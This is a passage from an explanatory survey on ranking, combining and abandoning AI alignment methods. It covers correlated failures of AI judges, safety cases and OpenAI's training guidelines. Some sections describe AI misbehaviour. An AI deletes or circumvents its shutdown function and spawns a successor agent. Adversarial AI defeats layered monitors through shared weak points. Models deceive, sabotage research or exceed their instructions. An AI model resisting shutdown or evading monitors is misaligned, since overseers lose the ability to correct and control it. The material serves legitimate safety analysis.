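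Some of the ratings are in doubt because Dung and Mai's text is inconsistent with their table, both in the October 2025 preprint and in the version published in July 2026. In the text, they call extreme capability a failure mode of Scientist AI, but in the table they mark it as unclear. They also write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but in the table they rate it as free of both. If the text is right, Scientist AI has two failure modes, the same number as representation engineering, and iterated amplification has four. Dung and Mai's claim that Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest failure modes would then be wrong about iterated amplification.

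### Which combinations leave a gap

Dung and Mai recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering, which they say would prevent almost all of the failure modes. In one passage they describe representation engineering as prone only to deception. Their table and detailed discussion add dangerous generalisation, because a model trained this way may learn to deceive more effectively instead of becoming honest. Debate is also prone to dangerous generalisation, so the combination doesn't protect against it.

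The combination also provides less backup than it appears to, because under some conditions only one of its methods works. If models start pretending to be aligned early in training, only debate still works. If they collude, or if judging work is as hard as doing it, only representation engineering does. The case for debate's resistance to deception rests on formal results, and Dung and Mai regard its success in practice as an open question.

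Representation engineering and Scientist AI are the only pair that covers every row of the table. But the first row is misleading here, because a cheap method doesn't make an expensive one affordable. If developers refuse to pay for Scientist AI, they are left with only representation engineering.

Some techniques may not work together. RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering fit the usual way of building a model, in which safety training comes after the model has acquired most of its abilities. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a system acquires its abilities and its alignment together, and Scientist AI needs a new design. Dung and Mai suggest keeping some incompatible methods in reserve. If AI systems began to resist being shut down, for example, developers could switch to a training method that makes such resistance less likely.

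Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and it is best read as a list of possible common causes of failure. Most of the conditions it lists concern how AI develops in general, so a test on today's models may not reveal them. A developer could measure a very low joint failure rate for RLHF and AI feedback and still see both fail at once when models become good enough at deception.

### Measurements of joint failure

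Researchers have recently begun to measure whether safeguards fail on the same cases. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested five safeguards on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns. The other four were AI models acting as judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

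| Pair | Dangerous actions each misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge together did about as well as two independent safeguards would. But the two judges together let through almost five times as many dangerous actions as they would have if their failures were independent.

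Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers. This is the logarithm of the joint miss rate divided by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the safeguards' individual miss rates. For the two judges, it is log 0.052 / log 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge adds roughly a third of what an independent one would.

The choice of judges made little difference. A safeguard could also refer an action to a person, and when Yang counted these referrals as misses, every pair of judges was worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers. The rules paired with any one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies made their errors only slightly more independent. Yang later added a DeepSeek model, which missed many of the same actions as the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

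On that count, all five safeguards missed the same two of the 560 dangerous actions, or one in 280. If they had failed independently at their measured rates, all five would have missed about one action in 26,000. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference is very large.

Yang also measured marginal value directly by adding one safeguard to each of the four possible groups of three judges and counting how many of that group's misses the safeguard caught.

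| Addition | Dangerous actions it misses alone | Extra catches, summed over the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| The 174 rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| The same rules plus extra rules for cloud computing | 11.1% | 86 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% | 22 |
| A simple list of 50 forbidden patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rules and the fourth judge are about equally accurate alone, but the rules add roughly four times as much to the other three judges. The extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule set's misses by a fifth but added nothing to the combination, because the judges already caught all those actions. The list of 50 patterns missed six out of seven dangerous actions but caught a few that three judges had missed. These figures again count referrals to a person as misses. If referrals count as catches, the rules' lead over a fourth judge shrinks to 31 against 21, so a developer needs to know whether anyone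 will review the referred actions.

There are good reasons not to treat fixed rules as a general solution. Nobody was attacking the safeguards in Yang's study, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them. The standard rules also missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a cloud-computing set they weren't designed for. Yang tried to show statistically that the rules and the judges fail independently, but the data showed only that any correlation was too weak to detect. On another research team's collection of risky commands, where every safeguard missed most cases, the failures of the rules and a judge were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

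### Why safeguards miss the same cases

Safeguards can fail together without sharing any component, because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose 90% of cases are so easy that two methods never miss them, while each method misses half of the remaining 10%, independently of the other. Each method then fails in 5% of all cases. Multiplying the two rates predicts that both will fail in 0.25% of cases, but both actually fail in 2.5%, ten times as many.

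Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that the failures of seven combined safeguards for language models were correlated. Differences in case difficulty explained much of the correlation. Estimates based on tests of single safeguards were lower than the combination's actual failure rate. In Yang's data, difficulty could explain 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint failures, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted misses.

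If judges fail together because the same cases are difficult for all of them, replacing one with a similar judge from another company won't help much. A developer needs a method that tends to fail on different cases. For example, a long, confusing command may mislead every language model but still contain a phrase that a simple rule can match.

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic compared two ways of strengthening a small text classifier. Adding a probe, which reads the protected model's activations, helped substantially more than adding a second text classifier. The probe's scores also correlated less closely with the first classifier's than the second classifier's scores did, although all three had learned from the same kind of data. What a safeguard examines may therefore matter more than where its training data comes from.

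Using AI models to check other AI models could make joint failures more likely. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Having five programs vote on each answer gave less than half the improvement that independent errors would have allowed.

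More capable models also make more similar mistakes, according to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Similarity increased only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain this trend. If the trend continues, each new generation of AI judges may miss fewer errors individually but also catch fewer of the errors that other judges miss. The study covers models from early 2025 or before, but Yang's results suggest that errors still overlap considerably in newer models.

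### Whether an AI could make every safeguard fail at once

The researcher Beren Millidge has argued that a combination of imperfect methods can be enough for alignment, and he rejects the idea that people are doomed without a single complete solution. He points out that engineers add safety margins and redundant supports to bridges rather than trying to make them indestructible, and that computer security relies on overlapping defences because provably secure systems are extremely expensive or impossible to build.

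Millidge groups the available methods into those that try to give an AI system good goals, those that limit its capabilities, and those that contain it if its goals are bad. A method with a known weakness can still be useful if another method keeps the AI out of situations where the first one fails.

He accepts that failures may not be independent and that a sufficiently powerful AI might break every safeguard at once, but he thinks this is unlikely in practice for two reasons. First, the AI doesn't know exactly which safeguards are in place, and if the developers are careful, it can't find out without setting off an alarm. Second, many safeguards limit how much planning and computation the AI can use, which leaves it less able to attack the others.

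The main objection is that an intelligent adversary looks for whatever the safeguards have in common, such as the computer they all run on or an employee who can switch them all off, so failures aren't random. Suppose ten safeguards each fail independently in 10% of attempts, but the AI has a 2% chance of persuading that employee. Its chance of getting past all ten is about 2%, not one in ten billion. This is the same limit as in the beta-factor model, except that the adversary is trying to raise it. Armstrong argues that most systems able to defeat each of two methods can also defeat both, which amounts to β approaching 1 as AI becomes more capable. Several safeguards failed together in the Hugging Face break-in.

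The objection doesn't show that adding a safeguard is useless. Getting past two safeguards is never easier than getting past the stronger one, unless one weakens the other, as Petri did to plain chat in some AuditBench audits. But if an AI can defeat any safeguard below a certain strength, developers with limited budgets should spend their money on one safeguard above that strength rather than ten below it.

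Millidge's first reason is probably the weaker one for today's systems. Developers publish many of their methods, models can learn about them from training data, and outside experts can't test a safeguard properly without knowing how it works. Secrecy is more dependable when it comes from random selection. Suppose people review a random 10% of an AI's actions and recognise every harmful action they review. An AI that needs ten harmful actions to carry out a plan has only about a 35% chance of avoiding detection, even if it knows how the system works.

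His second reason is stronger, because a limit on computation or access works whether or not the AI knows about it. Multiplying failure rates leaves out this advantage, since the limit also lowers the failure rates of the other methods. But an AI that gets around the limit will also be better at defeating those methods.

The most useful advice for developers combining safeguards is to choose ones with little in common. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will respond, recommends that safeguards rely on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted component can't defeat them all. Two monitors that read the same log, run on the same model and report to the same manager lack all three kinds of independence.

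Some of the most independent safeguards lie outside the AI system. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the example of controls on the materials needed for an attack. Someone who gets past every filter on a model and obtains instructions for a weapon still has to buy the materials, and a supplier's checks don't depend on anything the model does. The report also warns that defence in depth is unlikely to be sufficient on its own. Controls on materials, for instance, would not stop an AI system that attacks computer networks.

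## Weighing cost, adoption and other criteria

The safety tax is the money, time or performance that a developer gives up by using a safety method. It would be zero if the safe way to build a system were also the cheapest and best way, and total if developers only knew how to build the system in an unsafe form.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began checking much more of what its models do with tools. It estimates that these checks add 20% to the computation they cover, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Stricter security in its research systems also caused significant costs and delays. In August 2026, OpenAI still had many workloads for its Astra models on hold while it moved them to safer environments. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic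 delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, though Anthropic said no safety incident prompted the delay.

A developer pays for a delay once, but pays for extra computation every time the model runs. For a model that millions of people use, a method with a large one-off cost may therefore be cheaper than one that adds computation to every run.

### A strict method and a light one

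A high safety tax also limits how many developers will use a method. If all systems carry the same risk, the total effect of a method is

share of total risk removed = share of systems covered × share of risk removed per system

Suppose a strict method is expensive and a light one is cheap.

| Method | Risk removed per system | Systems covered | Total risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% | 20% | 18% |
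| Light | 40% | 80% | 32% |

The strict method is more than twice as effective where it is used, but the light method does more good overall. Perfecting the strict method would barely help, because it covers only a fifth of systems and so can't remove more than a fifth of the risk. Making it cheaper would help more. The strict method would do more good than the light one once it covered more than about 36% of systems.

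The ranking can change if some systems are much more dangerous than others. Suppose there are ten systems, and the two that use the strict method carry half the total risk. The strict method then removes 45% of the risk, while the light method, used on those two systems and six of the others, removes 35%. Coverage should therefore be measured as the share of total risk covered, which may depend on a handful of leading companies.

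The best choice also depends on who is choosing. A developer who can afford the strict method should use it, whatever others do. A research funder or a standards body has more reason to consider how much each method would reduce risk across all developers.

Adoption can change even when the method stays the same. The strict method would remove 90% of the risk if a law made it compulsory and everyone complied. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 and has cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. With such standards, a cautious company would not lose ground to its rivals. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, had already committed OpenAI to pushing for mandatory national safety requirements in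 the United States. A common rule means that no company bears the tax alone, but it doesn't remove the tax, and it works only if someone enforces it. InfoCom points out that OpenAI's proposal leaves open how the rule would be enforced.

### Eleven proposals and four criteria

In 2020 the researcher Evan Hubinger compared eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI with machine learning, using two criteria for safety and two for competitiveness. He included competitiveness because, he argued, doing nothing is quite safe in itself but doesn't change what would have happened anyway.

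Outer alignment is about whether a system that perfectly met the training objective would do what people want. Inner alignment is about the system that training produces, which may have picked up a different goal. A proposal is competitive in training if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it and keep some of that lead. It is competitive in performance if the finished system can do the work people want from it. Hubinger kept the last two criteria separate because developers can't always get better performance through more training.

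Two of the proposals fare very differently on these criteria. In the first, developers use reinforcement learning to train an AI in a complex environment with many other agents. Before anyone uses it, they inspect it with transparency tools, a form of interpretability. The second is a version of iterated amplification in which developers repeatedly train a model to imitate the answers a person gives with its help. The person regularly uses an earlier version of the model to help inspect the current one for deception.

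| Criterion | Reinforcement learning with transparency tools | Amplification with regular inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Depends on which behaviour succeeds in the environment, which is hard to predict. The agents might learn to cooperate only with one another. | Depends on whether a huge group of people consulting one another would give good answers. Developers can choose and instruct the people. |
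| Inner alignment | Inspection might catch a model with a mistaken goal, but probably not one that tries to deceive the inspectors. | Requires inspectors to catch deception as soon as it starts. |
| Training competitiveness | Could be poor, because this training is expensive, unless powerful AI requires it. | Probably good for reasoning and decisions, but not for fine physical movement. |
| Performance competitiveness | Depends on whether the environment can reward every skill people want. | Depends on whether people can divide hard tasks into easier ones. |

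Amplification looks safer here, but Hubinger doesn't rank the proposals overall, and his verdicts would hardly support a ranking. Most of them depend on then-unanswered questions, such as how good transparency tools would become. He also warns that these are his own versions of the proposals, which their inventors might not endorse.

One reader tried to grade the proposals, partly by how much they would trust each system in unfamiliar situations. They rated highly a proposal that learns a narrow set of human preferences and has no repeated safety checks. Another commenter thought it one of the least trustworthy on the list because it lacked those checks. The first reader replied that the repeated process in amplification was more trouble than it was worth, because it would favour whatever scored well in selection. Both had read the same analysis, but they disagreed about whether a central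 feature of most of the proposals made them safer.

Seven of the eleven proposals combine a way of extending human judgement with a way of catching hidden faults. The ways of extending judgement are amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people to evaluate a more capable system. Experiments on debate have since had mixed results. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a company might use debate to stop an AI research agent from sabotaging its work, for example by producing false results. Training through debate would teach the agent to be honest, and further training during use would keep it honest. The sketch also sets out the assumptions and research this would need, so debate was still some way from finished.

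Leading developers have stayed closer to the first proposal, training by reinforcement learning and then looking for faults. They have also had to add a kind of protection that the four criteria don't cover. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concedes that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during research it relies heavily on restricting what its models can access.

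### The risk of wrongly believing that a method works

Gordon Worley, another alignment researcher, ranks approaches by their risk of a false positive. A false positive occurs when people believe an approach will work, try it, and end up at least as badly off as if they had not tried it or had not built the technology. A false negative occurs when they reject an approach that would have worked. He argues that with a technology that could end humanity, people have more to lose from failure than to gain from success, so they should choose the approach with the lowest risk of a false positive, other things being equal.

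Worley compares three broad approaches. In ambitious value learning, an AI learns what people want and gives it to them. Iterated distillation and amplification is a family of methods that includes debate and Hubinger's amplification proposals. In normative embedded agency, developers build in decision rules that keep the AI's choices in line with human interests.

Without estimating any probabilities, he concludes that value learning is the least risky and embedded agency the most. His reasoning has three steps:

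1. Amplification has every risk of value learning, because the AI must still work out what people care about. It adds the risk that the AI comes to pursue other things as it grows more capable.
2. Embedded agency is riskier than amplification, because developers must predict a long chain of results in advance. Amplification lets them stop and check after each small step.
3. Embedded agency is also riskier than value learning, because it needs correct rules for every kind of decision and not only for learning values.

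The first step is the weakest, because Worley counts the chance to stop and check in amplification's favour when comparing it with embedded agency but ignores it when comparing it with value learning. If those checks catch many mistakes, amplification could be safer than value learning. Worley admits that his descriptions may be unfair to the approaches, and that nobody is likely to try embedded agency alone. His main aim was to demonstrate the method of comparison.

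His preference for caution depends on the stakes. Suppose a method that works brings a gain *G*, and one that fails causes a loss *L*, both compared with not trying it. If the chance that it works is *p*, trying it is worthwhile on average only when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

If the loss and the gain are equal, *p* must exceed 50%. If the loss is 99 times the gain, *p* must exceed 99%.

False confidence in a method does the most harm when it leads people to take a risk they would otherwise have avoided and can't undo. For example, a developer might stop monitoring a powerful model because a new training method seems to have made it honest. Rejecting a useful method does more harm than false confidence when failures are easy to notice and reverse, or when the system will be used with or without the method. In the latter case, a useless filter only wastes the money spent on it, as long as nobody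 relaxes another safeguard because of it. Much of the danger of overrating a method therefore comes from relying on it, which developers can often avoid while still using it.

### Asking experts

Another way to rank very different lines of work is to ask people who know them. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Expert Survey*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Each person rated only the areas they knew.

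The experts rated their agreement with two claims about each area from 1 to 5. The claim about importance was that solving the area's main problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in damage. The claim about tractability was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score of up to 25. They left out 29 areas with too few ratings and ranked the other 76.

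| Rank | Research area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 4 | Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 32 | Debate | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 14.35 |
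| 44 | Access control and secure interfaces | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| 47 | Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) | 12.89 |
| 63 | Recursive reward modelling | 3.22 (9) | 3.13 (8) | 10.07 |
| 69 | Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | 3.10 (10) | 2.80 (10) | 8.68 |
| 76 | Mathematical analysis of how training reduces a model's errors | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

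The top of the list is mostly ways to measure or watch for danger, while theoretical work is at the bottom. Monitoring of AI agents probably has the most secure high ranking, because nine people rated it and largely agreed. The first-place ranking is much less secure. If one of the three people who rated that item's importance had given it a 4 instead of a 5, its score would have been 19.83 and it would have come third.

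A ranking depends as much on the scoring rule as on the ratings. The experts rated access control among the four most important areas, but it ranked 44th because they doubted that $10 million would achieve much. A government with a hundred times that budget might reasonably put it near the top. Averages can also hide disagreement. Work on verifiable AI architectures ranked 45th with middling scores, but the experts disagreed about it more than about any other area.

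O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the survey as one piece of evidence among many. Most invitations went to people who had published in the areas on the list, and because the replies were anonymous, nobody can check whether respondents favoured their own field. The 29 missing areas include everything on privacy and fairness, so readers can't judge their value from their absence. The replies also predate most of the experiments and incidents of 2025 and 2026.

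The ranking is also about research rather than methods for immediate use. AI feedback's 69th place reflects what the experts expected from further work, and doesn't mean that developers who already use it should stop. A method can also be safe in principle but hard to develop, so amplification's modest place doesn't contradict Dung and Mai, who gave it few failure modes.

### How weights change the order

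Hubinger's criteria, Worley's risk and the survey's ratings don't specify how much weight each consideration should get. A small example with invented scores out of ten shows the effect of choosing different weights. A high affordability score means a low safety tax.

| Method | Protection | Affordability | Average with equal weights | Average with 75% of the weight on protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
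| A | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| D | 7 | 4 | 5.5 | 6.25 |

B ranks first when the criteria have equal weights, but A ranks first once protection gets more than 62.5% of the weight. Two people who agree on every score in the table could therefore choose different methods because they weight protection differently.

They can at least agree to drop C. B dominates it by being better on both criteria, so C can't win under any weights. D is cheaper than A and gives more protection than B, so neither dominates it, but it never comes first in a weighted average, whatever the weights. That leaves A and B. To choose between them, they only need to decide whether protection deserves more or less than 62.5% of the weight, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure.

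Multiplying the scores, as the survey did, gives yet another order, with B first at 48 and A, which offers the most protection, last at 27. Both multiplication and averaging let a low price make up for poor protection, which is acceptable when every method in the comparison is safe enough but a serious mistake when none is.

### When the best method is not good enough

Even the top-ranked method may leave more risk than the adequacy threshold allows. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states such a threshold in words. A system with "High" capability in a dangerous area needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. A system with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

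Engineers in other industries write a safety case to show that a system meets such a threshold. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) equates "safe enough" with posing no unacceptable risk. Anthropic considers a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible, and says a case should ideally end with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

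Suppose a company wants to use an AI system as a researcher, and will accept a 0.01% chance of severe harm from sabotage. With invented numbers, its safety case might make three claims:

1. The chance that the system attempts serious sabotage is at most 10%.
2. If it does, the chance that the monitors miss the attempt is at most 5%.
3. If they miss it, the chance of severe harm before anyone can repair the damage is at most 20%.

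Multiplying these gives 0.1%, which is ten times too high, so the system shouldn't go into use even if its monitors are the best in existence. The company could find monitors that miss only 0.5% of attempts, or lower one of the other two figures by limiting what the system can do. It would also have to show that the 5% miss rate applies to the kind of sabotage this system would attempt, because a rate measured on clumsier models could be far too low.

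A safety case holds only for stated conditions. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that engineers usually cover a defined range of environments and concentrate on harm from intended use, not from attacks. Neither restriction suits a general-purpose AI system, because people use it for almost anything and some deliberately attack it. Long argues that applying safety case methods to advanced AI immediately raises unsolved scientific problems, so it isn't clear how to use the methods or whether they would work.

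### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that a safety case for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

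OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and have their own models attack the systems that contain them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Several senior managers should review each case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports. If nobody responds to a serious alert in time, the run should pause automatically. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's later use, but by November OpenAI required a safety review before a model advanced to each new stage. It acknowledged that its new requirements slowed releases.

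These precautions are sensible, but listing them does not show that the remaining risk is low enough. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. The post also describes OpenAI's decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model proved more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its instructions. The decision illustrates how a comparison between models can be used in place of a safety threshold. Doing worse than its predecessor was a good reason to hold the model back, but an improvement would not have shown that it was safe enough.

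OpenAI has also proposed industry-wide capability thresholds. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building systems beyond these thresholds, and the first test should be whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, as Anews reports. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing a threshold.

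The most direct criticism comes from *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), which argues against a scheme in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if it can't. Westover objects that a check on deployment comes too late and does nothing about dangers such as the theft of a company's discoveries. Westover's deeper objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Reviewers would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to let progress continue, so companies would probably carry on much as before, but with the reviewers' approval.

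OpenAI's guidelines partly address the first objection because they apply during training. They do less to address the second because the managers who can veto all work for the company, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee their decisions. If Westover is right that no convincing case is possible yet, a company that applied its threshold strictly would have to stop before building such a model, however well its safeguards compared with everyone else's.

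## Deciding whether to refine a method or give it up

When no available method is good enough, researchers can try to improve one, or drop it and look for another. They may spend years repairing a method that could never have worked, or abandon one that a small change would have fixed.

### Problems that come back after each fix

Arbital's *Patch resistance*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a reason for giving up early. A problem is patch-resistant if most simple fixes don't remove it but cause it to reappear in another form. One example is an AI with a shutdown button:

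1. The programmers write a shutdown function into the AI's code. The AI can edit its own code and will achieve more of its goal if it keeps running, so it deletes the function.
2. The programmers take a million points off the AI's score if it deletes or blocks the function. The AI leaves the function alone but writes another one that restarts it after each shutdown.
3. The programmers take off a million points if the AI keeps operating after a shutdown. The AI builds a separate agent that carries on its work while it is switched off.

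Both penalties block an action without removing the AI's reason for taking it. An AI can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays in operation, so it looks for another way to stay in operation.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the general pattern. If programmers penalise an AI's best plan, its next choice may be the most similar plan that the penalty doesn't cover. Suppose an AI's goal is to make people happy, and it scores giving them heroin at 100 points, cocaine at 98, a newly invented drug at 97 and telling jokes at 20. If the programmers add a heavy penalty for heroin, the AI switches to cocaine and loses only two points. It will tell jokes only once the programmers have ruled out every plan that scores more than 20, and a more capable AI will think of plans they have missed.

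According to Arbital, the pattern arises when an AI searches for ways to reach a goal, has too many options to list, and lacks an exact definition of what people value. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square works because the programmers can check the other eight. In chess, nobody can list all the good moves, but a program can still learn to play well because "winning" has an exact definition.

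The search can also come from people. Those looking for legal loopholes often settle on something very close to what the law has just banned, and attackers do the same with filters. A list of forbidden phrases may therefore be patch-resistant even if the model it protects has no goals of its own.

According to Arbital, a system that programmers have patched until it works will probably fail badly when it becomes much more capable. In a discussion of the nearest unblocked strategy, Christiano agreed that maximising a goal while ruling out bad solutions one at a time looks doomed. But he took this as an argument only against AIs that pursue an explicitly defined goal, and he expected most sensible researchers to work on other designs. The reply was that these other systems would probably also end up searching for the best option at some point.

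A patch-resistant problem may still be solvable. Arbital gives an example from the history of AI. A burglar or an earthquake can set off a burglar alarm, so an alarm probably means a burglar unless there has just been an earthquake. Programmers who tried to express such reasoning in formal logic needed more and more special rules. Researchers later developed causal models, which handle it with a single structure. It was right to stop adding rules and look for another way to solve the problem.

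### Plans that may miss the hard part

Soares makes a similar complaint about whole research plans. He expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's capabilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its alignment does not, and he thinks most plans assume this problem won't arise. One proposal is to make AI systems truthful and then ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares objects that developers would first need to know how to keep a highly capable system directed at any goal they chose. He thinks they have basically no idea how to do this even for a much simpler goal, such as making diamonds.

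He also criticises work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which aims to train a "reporter" that reveals what an AI knows, including any plan to deceive people. The AI might gain new abilities from its own thinking instead of training, much as people owe many of their abilities to culture rather than to their genes. Further training might then be too slow to correct the AI, and the reporter might no longer understand the AI's concepts.

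Soares doesn't conclude that other researchers should stop. He strongly supports more work on interpretability, for instance, although he doubts it will solve the central problem. He also warns that he may have misunderstood some of the plans he criticises.

Christiano rejects most proposals too, but for more specific reasons. He proposes a training method and then looks for a plausible story in which it produces a dangerous AI. If he finds even one, he drops that version of the method. He and his colleagues at the Alignment Research Center then add the gap to a list of problems and look for either a technique that closes it or a general reason why nothing can.

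This practice saves time because it can eliminate an idea before anyone spends months building it. It suits a search for methods that must work on AI systems far more capable than today's. It would be a poor way to choose safeguards for a current model, because there is a plausible story of how each available safeguard could fail, and the story alone doesn't show how often that failure would occur.

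Christiano considers the sharp left turn too vague to guide research. He has examined several ways an AI might gain abilities outside ordinary training, such as searching for good strategies internally or designing new algorithms. He found real problems but nothing that would justify abandoning ELK. He thinks researchers shouldn't become too pessimistic about a direction until they can see fairly concretely where it is stuck.

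A critic replied that stating the problem concretely may be the hardest part. If similar obstacles keep appearing in different plans, researchers should try to understand what those obstacles have in common, and mostly ignore plans that don't address them. Christiano answered that he didn't need a formal statement, only examples of how the difficulty would defeat particular approaches. He had not seen such examples for the sharp left turn.

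Christiano's standard is more useful for ranking methods, because an objection that applies to nearly every method can't help anyone choose between them. But researchers who follow the standard may neglect a danger that nobody can yet describe.

### The case for imperfect ideas

Adam Shimi, then at the AI alignment company Conjecture, wrote in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* that he wouldn't bet on any of the alignment proposals he knew of but wanted more work on many of them. He argued that science usually advances through ideas that are partly wrong. Copernicus's model of the solar system, for example, at first predicted observations less well than the Earth-centred model it eventually replaced.

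Shimi takes "productive mistakes" from the mathematician Goro Shimura's description of his colleague Yutaka Taniyama, who made many mistakes but mostly in the right direction. Shimi would judge an idea partly by what it could lead to. He has doubts about ELK, for instance, but values it because people who tried to solve it, or to explain why it was impossible, learned something about the wider problem.

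Commenters on the essay pointed out that people remember the bad-looking ideas that succeeded and forget the many others that were simply bad. A failed idea in mathematics may also be useful for some other problem, whereas AI safety researchers need to solve the specific problem they are working on. Some problems have no solution. Mathematicians proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve equations of the fifth degree, which gave others a reason to stop looking for one.

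In another online discussion, a participant worried that researchers reject ideas that might work because they aren't guaranteed to. If no idea comes with a guarantee, the field would then never develop any. A second participant replied that AI will certainly bring surprises, so a method that fails whenever something unexpected happens is bound to fail in practice. So when someone finds a case that defeats a method, they should ask how many other cases would defeat it for the same reason.

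The first participant wasn't convinced, because people often reason badly about methods they haven't tested. In this participant's view, even an idea as poor as rewarding an AI for making people smile had only been shown to be likely to fail. The second participant thought likely failure was enough reason for most people to move on, though one or two might keep working on an idea in case the majority was wrong.

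Another researcher made a related point about the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities. No known fast method solves every case, but fast methods may exist for restricted kinds of cases. Likewise, a theoretical objection to debate or ELK may rule out a perfect solution but not a useful one. Debate has since helped weaker judges in some experiments but not others, so the theoretical objections alone would have been a poor reason to drop it.

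### The value of one more attempt

Researchers can calculate when it is worth continuing to refine a weak method. Suppose each round of work costs $200,000, and a success would bring benefits worth $5 million. The researchers think there is a 50% chance that the method is fixable at all. If it is, each round has a 30% chance of fixing it. Each failed round makes it less likely that the method is fixable.

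| Failed rounds so far | Chance that the method is fixable | Chance that the next round succeeds | Expected benefit of the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15% | $750,000 |
| 1 | 41% | 12% | $618,000 |
| 2 | 33% | 10% | $493,000 |
| 4 | 19% | 6% | $290,000 |
| 5 | 14% | 4% | $216,000 |
| 6 | 11% | 3% | $158,000 |

The first round is well worth its cost even though it will probably fail. The researchers should stop after six failures, when the expected benefit of another round falls below $200,000. If they could spend the same money on a different method with an expected benefit of $500,000, they should switch after two failures.

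The result depends heavily on the initial estimate of how likely the method is to be fixable. Someone who puts that chance below about 13% should never start. Much of the disagreement between people like Soares and people like Shimi is probably about this estimate. Shimi would add that a failed round can also teach researchers something, which the calculation leaves out.

### The "bumpers" plan

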